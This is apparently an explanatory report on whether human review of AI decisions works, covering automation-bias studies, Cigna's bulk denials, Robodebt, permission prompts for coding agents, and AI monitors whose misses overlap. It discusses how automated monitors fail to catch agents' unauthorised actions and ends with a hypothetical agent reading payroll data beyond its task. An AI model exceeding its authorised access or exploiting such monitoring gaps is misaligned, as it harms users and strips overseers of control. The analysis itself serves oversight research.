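Bias is harder to see than a tumor, because a single decision rarely reveals it. In the experiment that the EDPS describes, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied recruitment and lending professionals in Italy and Germany, and the researchers also held interviews and workshops. The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), reports that the professionals followed the AI's advice in 55 percent of cases, whether or not it was biased.

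The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) had earlier said instead that they "largely ignored AI advice". The two descriptions may be compatible, because if each decision was a choice between two options, people who ignored the advice would still agree with it about half the time.

Either way, the reviewers weren't filtering out the bias. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, 20 of them discriminatory, and a reviewer follows 55 percent of each kind. She isn't trusting the system blindly, but her review is no more useful than if she were, because she stops nine of the discriminatory recommendations and also overturns 36 of the 80 sound ones.

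### Doctors working with language models

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 doctors on multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. The doctors answered each question alone, then saw an answer from CORA, an assistant that cites medical sources and is built on the language model Llama 4 Scout. They judged whether the sources supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

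Over 736 decisions, the doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones. Of the 46 doctors, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse.

The published counts also imply that CORA alone was right about 87 percent of the time, which is better than the doctors did with its help. The doctors caught about a third of CORA's errors but rejected about one in ten of its correct answers, mostly by sticking to a wrong answer of their own. Because CORA was right far more often than wrong, these mistaken rejections outnumbered the errors they caught, and their final answers contained 128 errors, compared with a little over 90 in CORA's.

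The cited sources had a strong influence. When CORA was right and doctors had initially been wrong, they switched to its answer 77 percent of the time if at least one source seemed to support it, and 34 percent otherwise. When CORA was wrong and doctors had been right, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support CORA's, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't vary the sources at random, so doctors who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more favorably.

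*AI Consilium* (2026) reports similar results from studies with other models. In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a second trial, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patients' care but took longer, and they didn't clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors again improved with AI but weren't clearly better than the AI alone.

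### Teams compared with the better of the two

The most thorough early summary is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured people alone, AI alone and both together. A second analysis by the same researchers, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), covers 420 papers on generative AI and has almost no studies in common with the first.

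Both analyses express results as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 means the average person with AI does better than about 70 percent of people without it.

| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

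On average, people do a task better with AI than without it, but a person and an AI working together usually do worse than the better of the two would alone. Newer models haven't changed this pattern.

The second comparison is demanding, because an employer may not know beforehand which of the two is better. It also rests on far less evidence in the 2026 analysis, where only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects come from experiments that tested AI alone. For that analysis, AI agents searched for papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. In both analyses, results varied so widely between experiments that the averages are a poor guide to any particular workplace.

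### A screening trial in which AI helped

The strongest favorable evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two of them would read it. This reduced reading work by 44 percent and increased cancer detection by 29 percent.

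*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results on interval cancers, which screening missed and doctors diagnosed within about two years. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. With AI, screening found 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it. Screening correctly cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women in both groups.

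The rate of interval cancers was 12 percent lower with AI, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher, so Lund University's headline, "fewer missed cancer cases", is a little too strong. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20 percent worse, and it did. The increase in the share of cancers found at screening is statistically clearer. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, while there were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Most of the increase in that share therefore comes from the additional cancers found at screening, some of which might never have caused harm.

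The MASAI trial is consistent with the meta-analyses because it compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who didn't, and such comparisons usually favor the group with AI. It didn't test whether the software would have done as well alone.

Still, MASAI's results are much better than those of the laboratory experiments on mammograms, and several differences may explain this. The Swedish radiologists used a real product on ordinary screening cases, and it was presumably wrong far less often than Dratsch's simulated system. Besides offering an opinion, the software selected the cases where a second radiologist was most likely to be useful. Dratsch's radiologists had to categorize every image while looking at a suggested answer.

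Feedback may matter too. When a radiologist calls a woman back, further tests show whether the suspicion was right. A missed cancer may be discovered only much later, so radiologists learn about their false alarms sooner than about the cancers they miss. Recruiters get even less feedback about the people they reject. MASAI changed the allocation of readings and added markings at the same time, so it can't show which of them produced the benefit.

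### Whether the proposed remedies work

Explanations are the most popular remedy, but the evidence for them is mixed. In the 2024 meta-analysis, they had no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together. A randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium*, found that biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and that visual explanations didn't eliminate the harm.

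In the 2026 analysis, by contrast, people gained more from AI when it provided explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this is an association and may reflect other features of those experiments. Explanations may also have improved results by making people accept more of the AI's advice. If the AI is usually better than the people it advises, accepting more of its advice will raise their average score even if they become worse at spotting its errors. The effect of CORA's sources fits this interpretation. An employer who wants reviewers to catch errors should therefore separately measure how explanations affect their response to wrong advice.

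Confidence displays had no significant effect in the 2024 analysis either. After his mammography experiment, Dratsch suggested using such displays, teaching radiologists how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions, but the experiment tested none of these. Simple warnings may not be enough. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect advice even when they knew the system was unreliable.

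Recording one's own judgment before seeing the AI's answer offers limited protection. All of Chanda's doctors did this, but when they had been right and CORA was wrong, they still gave up their answer about a third of the time. The study had no comparison group that saw CORA's answer first, so it is unclear whether recording their own answers made doctors less likely to give up correct ones. In Everett's trial, doctors improved whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs. Recording a first answer also lets an employer count how often the tool changes a reviewer's mind for better or worse, which is how Chanda and colleagues got their figures.

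There is little evidence that training people about AI makes them better at catching its errors. In an experiment that researchers described in The Parliament Magazine, people didn't learn to disregard an algorithm's poor advice, even after they were told how the algorithm worked and had used it for several rounds. Expertise in the task itself looks more promising. The very experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions best in both Dratsch's experiment and the aneurysm study, but these groups were small, and training can't give a new recruiter the equivalent of 15 years' experience.

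Planted errors, such as the fake weapons that keep airport screeners alert, are a good way to measure how well people catch errors. It is less clear how much they improve performance in other kinds of work. The radiologists in Dratsch's study saw 12 wrong suggestions among 40 and mostly followed them, so seeing errors isn't enough by itself. The immediate feedback that airport screeners get may be the essential part.

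An employer who uses planted errors to measure how well reviewers catch mistakes needs many of them. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20, her true catch rate could be from about 48 to 85 percent. If she catches 140 of 200, the range narrows to about 63 to 76 percent. The planted errors also have to be as hard to spot as the tool's real mistakes, or the measured rate will be too high. And if planting makes errors noticeably more common, reviewers may check more carefully, in which case the measured rate holds only while the planting continues.

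### Whether people lose the skill to check

People who rely on a tool for long enough might also become worse at the task itself, which would make them weaker reviewers. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, tested for this effect at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. Afterwards, the date of an examination determined whether doctors had AI's help. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after it.

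The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of these examinations before AI was introduced and 22.4 percent afterwards. The fall was 6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points.

The study doesn't prove that the doctors lost skill, because other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity for other patients, and the clinics' total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The second group of patients was somewhat younger and included more men. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that it is unclear whether all the later patients without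 AI were randomly allocated.

After AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations with its help and 22.4 percent without it. The rate had been 28.4 percent before, although the gap between that and the rate with AI could be due to chance. These results would fit a loss of skill that the tool only partly made up for. They would also fit busier clinics or different patients, either of which could have reduced detection both with and without AI.

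A Norwegian trial found no sign that doctors lost skill after using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before, 26.7 percent during and 27.2 percent after. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 percent while using AI. Their rate afterwards was 36.3 percent, but this wasn't clearly different from before once the researchers allowed for differences between individual doctors, so the trial found no sign of lasting learning either.

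The two studies used different tools and measures. The Norwegian result is also uncertain enough to allow for a moderate loss, such as a fall from 28 to about 23 percent for the experienced doctors. Neither study can show what happens after years of use, or to doctors who learn the job with AI from the start.

### When a person adds accuracy

The 2024 meta-analysis describes an experiment with two tasks that show what seems to matter most. Participants had to identify birds in pictures or spot fake hotel reviews. The interface and the AI's accuracy were the same for both tasks. The last column shows how often the person, the AI or both would be right if they made their mistakes independently.

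| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |

In both tasks, a person who always knew whether to trust their own judgment or the AI's could easily have beaten the AI. People came close to that in the bird task. In the hotel review task, where they did little better than chance, they overruled the AI when it was right. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Across the 2024 experiments, people and AI together did better than people alone when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

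People are also useful when an error is easy to recognise once they look. The Parliament Magazine's examples include drivers who intervened when their self-driving car was getting into danger, users who spotted chatbots' factual errors, and British child-welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's wrong advice. Giving people and the AI different parts of the task may also help. In the 2026 analysis, experiments that divided the work this way had better results, though most of the 2024 experiments had given a person the AI's answer and the final say.

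Human review is likely to reduce accuracy when the tool is clearly better than the reviewer and the reviewer can overrule it on every case. Review also offers little protection when the tool fails to flag a problem, when wrong advice comes with convincing support, or when a bias shows up only across many decisions. An employer can test whether review improves accuracy by giving the same past cases, with known answers, to its reviewers alone, to the tool alone, and to reviewers using the tool. If reviewers using the tool do worse than the tool alone, the employer could limit them to the kinds of cases in which they are more accurate than the tool.

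## Review that exists only on paper, and review of AI agents

The doctors and recruiters in these experiments had time to look at each case and were free to disagree with the tool, but reviewers at work may not have that time or freedom. An organisation can truthfully report that a person signed every decision even if it has made review a formality by giving people too little time per case, setting targets that penalise disagreement, withholding the facts behind a recommendation, or denying reviewers the authority to reverse it.

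Two well-documented cases show how this happens. One system matched codes, and the other divided people's yearly income by 26. Neither used machine learning, but the cases are still relevant because a more sophisticated system would have left the reviewers in the same position.

### Cigna's bulk denials

In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how the US health insurer Cigna rejected certain claims. Its PxDx system (short for "procedure to diagnosis") checks each billed test or treatment against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers it necessary. If the patient's diagnosis is on the list, Cigna pays automatically. If not, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by the company, who signs the denial. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

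According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At six minutes per claim, the same work would have taken 125 doctors six hours a day.

The doctors also lacked information about the patients. Former employees said the doctors signed denials in batches without seeing any patient records. A doctor who knows only that two codes don't match can't discover that the patient needed the test.

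Each month, Cigna's medical directors received a scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. Debby Day, a former medical director, later described similar pressure in her own reviews. "Deny, deny, deny. That's how you hit your numbers," she said in Rucker and Armstrong's *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients' Cases Too Quickly*. The company replied that it didn't use the scores to track individual doctors, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *What We're Reading*. The PxDx scorecards did list doctors by name, but they may have served another purpose.

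On paper, the doctors had the authority to approve a claim, but they had little reason to use it, and Cigna had a financial reason to keep the review short. Former executives told ProPublica that rejecting a claim in the ordinary way could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had paid many small ones. In 2014 the company considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. It expected to reject 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. Having a doctor examine each file would probably have cost more than it saved.

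In *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, Cigna responds that it uses PxDx for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, after the patient has received them, and automatically pays 94 percent of the claims. A patient's doctor can resubmit a rejected claim with a corrected code. These conditions limit the harm, but the complaint concerns the other 6 percent. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a lawsuit over PxDx, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but offers no other. It also argues that its doctors could work efficiently because they relied on coverage policies based on medical research. That is a reasonable defense of automatic denials, but it implies that the doctor's signature adds little to the review.

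The lawsuit has not produced a verdict. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), a federal court in California dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits. It also dropped three of the six plaintiffs from the remaining claims, because Cigna had presented undisputed evidence that PxDx hadn't handled their cases. The others could still argue that Cigna had broken its duty to follow the terms of their plans, which promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. The court rejected Cigna's reading of those terms as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

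At that stage the court had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, so it did not decide whether Cigna's doctors had spent 1.2 seconds per claim. Another plaintiff left the case in August 2026. The parties' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed later that month, lists two remaining plaintiffs and a trial date of November 30, 2027. The court had not yet decided whether those two plaintiffs could represent other patients.

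### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, was meant to recover welfare overpayments. Officials took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, although benefits depended on actual earnings in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earned $26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and received benefits for the second half. Averaging assigns her $1,000 in every fortnight, so she appears to have concealed $13,000 of income while on benefits.

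The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, made 57 recommendations. It found that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted by Prime Minister Albanese in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

Before Robodebt, compliance officers investigated such discrepancies by hand, handling about 20,000 files a year, according to barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). By late 2016 the government was sending out about 20,000 letters a week, and no plausible number of officers could have kept up. Cigna had at least kept a human signature, but the commission found "no meaningful human intervention" in how Robodebt's online phase calculated debts and notified people of them, according to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023).

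The government instead left the checking largely to welfare recipients, as a Senate committee explains in the Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*. They had to show what they had earned in particular fortnights, sometimes years earlier. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *AIAL OCI Speech and Paper* called the debts "accurate decisions", given the information the department had at the time. The department couldn't tell from its data that the debts were wrong, because the data didn't include fortnightly earnings. An auditor makes a similar mistake by checking a health-care tool's predictions against the spending data the tool was built on.

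Staff could do little to correct the system. The commission described it as a set of business rules that could not depart from defined actions, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The commission also recommended better ways for frontline staff to raise concerns and for managers to respond. The government had proposed the scheme as a budget measure, so managers who listened to such concerns would have risked the promised savings.

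A newer Australian system may have the same weakness. According to an opinion piece in The New Daily (2026), a program now calculates aged care support packages, and the person who assesses the applicant and enters the data can't override the result.

### Who takes the blame

If a person signs a decision, others can blame that person when it goes wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone" in her 2019 article of that name. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, protecting the technical system and the organisation behind it, even if the operator had little control.

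On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It kept changing its classification of her and never identified her as a pedestrian, because Uber hadn't designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. When it recognised the danger, with 1.2 seconds left, a one-second delay meant to prevent false alarms held back the braking. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving and reduced the crew from two people to one.

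The operator was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash, but it also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and doing too little about the inattention that automation encourages. Uber's choices had made her attention almost the only safeguard, yet only she faced criminal charges. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

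### Whether oversight rules make things worse

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. He argues that the policies can then do harm by making a flawed system look acceptable. An agency can adopt a questionable tool, point to the employee who has the final say, and shift responsibility from itself and the vendor to that employee.

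Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm for a decision at all, and to show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, before it adopts the tool. The public would then review the plan and approve or reject it. Robodebt would probably have failed such a test. Officials could have taken a few hundred old files with complete payslips and compared the averaged debts with the real ones. These requirements would delay adoption, even of tools that would improve on a bad manual process, and a small trial may not reveal how reviewers behave after a year on the job.

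One reply to Green is that, besides catching errors, review gives people a hearing and someone who must answer for the decision. Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose $350 vitamin D test Cigna refused to cover, appealed and lost, then took the case to an outside doctor, who read his records and found the test justified. Statistics on the system's accuracy would not have got his money back. But the hearing helped only because the outside doctor had the facts and the power to reverse the decision, and he didn't win until seven months after the test. Requiring evidence beforehand doesn't rule out such appeals.

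### Permission prompts

Users of AI agents often turn review into a formality. Many agents pause and show a permission prompt before a sensitive action, such as running a command or sending an email. The user can allow the action, refuse it or, in some products, allow all similar actions from then on.

Suppose a programmer gets 100 prompts a day, and one request in 1,000 would do damage. If she reads each prompt for 20 seconds, she spends 33 minutes a day and finds one bad request every ten working days. If she approves everything unread, she saves that time and rarely suffers harm, so she learns to stop reading. Repetition also dulls attention directly. Anderson and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains while they looked at computer security warnings, and found that visual processing dropped sharply the second time they saw a warning.

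Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93 percent of permission prompts. This doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published a month earlier, the company described how habits change with experience. New users let the agent run without any prompts in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does between two messages from the user.)

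So experienced users seem to move from approving actions beforehand to watching and stepping in when needed. That can be a sensible use of attention, but the data can't show whether anyone was watching during the other 91 percent of turns. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

### Steps, plans and limits

Approving each step is only one way to supervise an agent.

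| What the person does | When it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each step | There are few steps, and each makes sense on its own | Problems that only become visible across several steps |
| Approves a plan | The agent follows the plan or stops to ask | Departures from the plan, and details it leaves out |
| Limits what the agent may touch | Someone can name the worst outcomes in advance | Mistakes within the permitted area |

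The manager could review the office agent's cleanup of customer records in three ways. If she approves each change separately, she may face 2,000 prompts. If she approves a plan to "merge duplicate records", she can consider whether merging is a good idea, but won't learn that the agent treats a father and son with the same name as one customer. If the agent works on a copy of the database and can't send email, she can let it finish and inspect the result. The agent will still merge the father and son, but only in the copy, so she can correct the mistake before it affects anyone.

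Limits on what an agent can access don't depend on anyone's attention. Anthropic said in 2025 that confining Claude Code to certain files and network connections had reduced permission prompts by 84 percent in its own use. The remaining prompts can then be reserved for actions that nobody can undo. In the company's 2026 data, only 0.8 percent of agents' actions appeared irreversible, although Claude made that classification. At that rate, 1,000 actions would produce eight prompts, few enough for a person to read carefully.

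### When nobody can check the work

When work is too long, too fast or too specialised for people to check step by step, they can often still judge its purpose, the limits on it and some of its results. A manager who can't read code can decide that an agent must not access the payroll, and can compare this month's invoices with last month's. A lawyer can check that the cases an agent cites exist and support its argument, which takes less time than repeating the research. She is less likely to notice that the agent missed an important case.

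If the agent works too fast for a person to review everything, it can hold its output until someone has read a sample. Suppose it drafts 2,000 emails and the manager reads 50 at random. If 5 percent contain an error, she has a 92 percent chance of seeing at least one. If only one email contains a disastrous mistake, she has a 2.5 percent chance of seeing it. Sampling is good for finding common faults but very likely to miss a rare catastrophic one, so she has to prevent catastrophes by limiting what the agent can do.

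A second AI system can read everything an agent produces. In OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024), people who reviewed code with help from a model trained to criticise it wrote more thorough critiques than people working alone, and reported fewer invented problems than the model did by itself.

Anthropic now offers a mode in which a model, rather than the user, approves many of Claude Code's actions. In the company's tests, this model wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary actions and missed 17 percent of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. Because the sample was so small, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent.

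Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them harmful, and a person reviews only those the model blocks. At these rates, she sees about 48 actions, of which about eight are harmful, and she can release the 40 harmless ones. But about two harmful actions never reach her, so she can't catch them however carefully she reviews.

AI-assisted review therefore depends on someone having measured how often the reviewing model misses errors in cases like the ones it will face. It also depends on that model catching errors the agent misses. Two copies of the same model may well miss the same errors, and even models from different companies are trained on much of the same text. The reviewing model also has to judge what the agent did, rather than rely on the agent's account of it.

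### Records that show whether review is real

An organisation that claims to review decisions should be able to produce records of the time reviewers spend per case, the share of decisions they override, the share of planted errors they catch, and the share of appeals that lead to a reversal.

A reviewer who spends 1.2 seconds on a medical file cannot have read it. A longer time does not prove that the review was good, because a file can stay open for ten minutes while the reviewer does something else.

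The override rate is the easiest record to collect, but it is also the easiest to misread because it doesn't measure whether the overrides were correct. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 decisions, 20 of them wrong, and two reviewers separately check them all and override 20 each. The first reviewer overrides exactly the wrong ones and leaves no errors. The second picks at random, corrects perhaps one error or none, and turns about 20 sound decisions into wrong ones, which raises the total to around 39 errors. Both have an override rate of 2 percent. A low rate can mean that the reviewer is inattentive or that the tool is very accurate, and a manager who sets a minimum rate will get overrides whether or not the decisions were wrong.

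A company could tell these two reviewers apart by planting errors. With an AI agent, it could occasionally insert a harmless test request that a careful user should refuse, as long as the request looks like ordinary work.

Reversals on appeal come from real cases, but only those that patients appeal. Cigna expected 5 percent of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. According to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023), the chair of a House committee suggested that the high success rate of these appeals meant patients were paying for care Cigna should have covered. The suspicion is fair, but people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. If patients appeal 50 of 1,000 denials and win 40, the other 950 could contain many errors or few. The insurer could find out by having independent doctors review a random sample of them with the full patient records.

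Somebody with the power to change the system also has to learn about the reversals. From 2017, members of the Australian tribunal that heard welfare appeals ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt, but the government kept using it until 2019. The Royal Commission recommended a system for telling senior officials about significant rulings.

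## Using the three together

When a tribunal overturns a dozen decisions for the same reason, the fault behind them has probably affected many people who never appealed. Helping those people takes all three mechanisms, each of which relies on the others. Somebody has to suspend the system, audit its past decisions and have staff redo the wrong ones.

### How the mechanisms depend on one another

An audit can supply the threshold for switching a tool off, although the auditor can't switch it off. For example, an employer could decide in advance to suspend its ranking tool if a group's impact ratio (its selection rate divided by the highest group's) falls below 0.8. Without such a rule, managers have to argue about the threshold while the tool keeps rejecting people.

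A reviewer is often the first person to see that something is wrong with a system as a whole. She can act on this only if she is allowed to use the kill switch herself or can quickly reach someone who is.

Switching off a hiring tool sends its work back to people. An employer that dismissed most of its recruiters when it bought the tool can hardly use the switch, because too few are left to do that work. The remaining recruiters may also be out of practice.

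The reviewers' decisions need auditing too. Suppose a tool selects 100 of 500 men and 90 of 500 women, so the women's selection rate is 0.9 times the men's. If the reviewers then remove 15 of the women and none of the men, the ratio falls to 0.75. An auditor who examines only the tool will miss this drop, and one who examines only the final result may blame the tool for it.

### The arithmetic of layers

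Suppose three safeguards each miss 10 percent of hazards. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three miss a given hazard is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent.

Now suppose that half of each safeguard's misses come from one cause that disables all three at once. That cause strikes in 5 percent of cases. In the other 95 percent, each safeguard still misses about 5.3 percent by itself. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), a paper on protecting the Large Hadron Collider and its underground experiments, describes this split for two barriers. For three, the joint miss rate is

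c + (1 − c) × q³ = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501

where c is the probability of the shared cause and q is each safeguard's remaining miss rate.

| Share of each safeguard's misses due to the shared cause | All three miss | Out of 10,000 hazards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 10 |
| A tenth | 1.1% | 107 |
| Half | 5.0% | 501 |
| All | 10% | 1,000 |

Even an unlikely shared cause accounts for most of the missed hazards. In the third row, adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would reduce missed hazards from 501 to 500, while halving the probability of the shared cause would reduce them to about 250.

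These figures assume that each safeguard could prevent the harm alone. Audits, reviews and stops often form a chain instead, even though an organisation could describe them as three layers of protection. An auditor has to notice the problem, a manager has to decide to suspend the tool, and the switch has to work. If each step succeeds 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chain fails 27 percent of the time.

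### Common-cause failure

When several failures share a cause, safety engineers call this a common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, credit the nuclear industry with leading work on these failures and date the first guideline on modelling them to 1975. The calculation above is a version of the beta-factor model, in which beta is the share of a component's failures that also disable the other components. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat describe this model as the de facto standard because the international safety standard IEC 61508 includes it.

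Using different people or products doesn't guarantee independence. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, programs written separately by people from the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that other researchers repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents using 23 models and again found many shared failures.

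Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how much the errors of automatic checks on AI agents overlap. The test used 1,119 labelled actions, of which 560 should have been blocked. Two AI judges each missed 10.5 percent of those 560. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same 1.1 percent, but both missed 5.2 percent, so each judge missed about half of the actions the other missed. Choosing judges from different vendors brought no clear improvement.

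A judge combined with a list of 174 text-matching rules did much better. The rules alone missed 13.4 percent, but the pair missed only 1.3 percent, close to the 1.4 percent expected if their misses were independent. Yang doesn't claim to have shown that they are, because so few joint misses leave a wide margin of error. The rules also missed 53 percent of harmful actions in a set of cloud-computing cases they weren't written for, and nobody in the test was trying to evade the checks. Still, the result supports combining different kinds of safeguard over adding more of the same kind.

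Audits, stops and human review have several likely causes of joint failure:

- **The same logs.** If a faulty data feed drops some applicants, the auditor can't count them, the monitoring program can't raise an alarm about them, and the recruiter never sees their files.
- **The same vendor.** One company may supply the tool, the audit data and the control for suspending it. An outage or a conflict of interest at that company then affects all three.
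- **The same mistaken specification.** If everyone accepts medical spending as the measure of medical need, the audit finds accurate predictions, the alarm stays silent, and the reviewer approves each decision because the predicted cost is right.
- **The same commercial pressure.** A company that needs to save money may audit less often, give reviewers less time and tolerate more signs of trouble before it stops a profitable service. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, list unwillingness to pay for safety among the failures that different methods of making AI safe may share.

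*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* suggests making two protections depend on different measurements, technologies, signal paths or power sources. Similarly, an employer could give its auditor the applicant records from its own recruitment system instead of the vendor's log. This doesn't help with a mistaken specification, which somebody has to question directly. It also doesn't remove commercial pressure, because the same managers usually pay for every safeguard.

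### A hiring tool that drifts

Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications a month, half from men and half from women. Its ranking tool selects 20 percent of the men and 18 percent of the women for interviews, so the women's impact ratio is 0.9. On March 1 the provider updates the model, and the women's rate falls to 14 percent, a ratio of 0.7. About 20 fewer women now get an interview each month. The employer audits the tool every January, using the previous calendar year's data.

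| Who could notice | When | Women who have lost an interview by then |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who tests the update on old applications | Before March 1 | 0 |
| HR, by checking monthly selection rates | Probably by the end of March | 20 |
| The annual auditor | January | 200 |
| A recruiter reading files | Probably never | No limit |

The change affects only about one woman per working day, and a recruiter who opens only the files the tool selects never sees hers.

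The January audit would find a ratio of about 0.73 for the whole year, because two good months partly offset ten bad ones. If the update had arrived on August 1, the ratio would have been 0.82 and the tool would have passed, although 100 women had lost an interview.

Monthly checks are much faster but less precise. If the true ratio is 0.7, the monthly figure falls below 0.8 about 83 percent of the time, and the chance that this happens at least once in two months is about 97 percent. But if the true ratio is still 0.9, the monthly figure also falls below 0.8 about 18 percent of the time, or roughly two false alarms a year. An alarm should prompt a second test rather than an immediate suspension.

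For the second test, HR can run a past month's applications through the new version and compare the results with the old version's recorded decisions. If the new version selects 70 of the 500 women where the old one selected 90, and still selects 100 of the men, the update almost certainly caused the drop. The applicants are the same in both runs, so a change in who applied can't explain the difference. The employer could run this test before using the update if the vendor announces the update and lets customers delay it.

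The HR manager can then suspend the tool for this employer, and the provider can restore the old version for everyone. Without the tool, recruiters need 100 hours a month to read the applications themselves at six minutes each, which is more than half of a full-time job.

If HR takes a week to test and suspend the tool after the first alarm, about 25 women will have lost an interview. The employer can reconsider their applications, but it may already have filled some of the jobs.

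### An agent at night

Suppose an agent is updating customer records overnight. At 1:00 a.m. it finds a password in an old file and starts reading payroll data, which has nothing to do with its task. It takes three actions a minute, slightly more than the average in the Hugging Face attack. A monitoring program detects the problem after five minutes.

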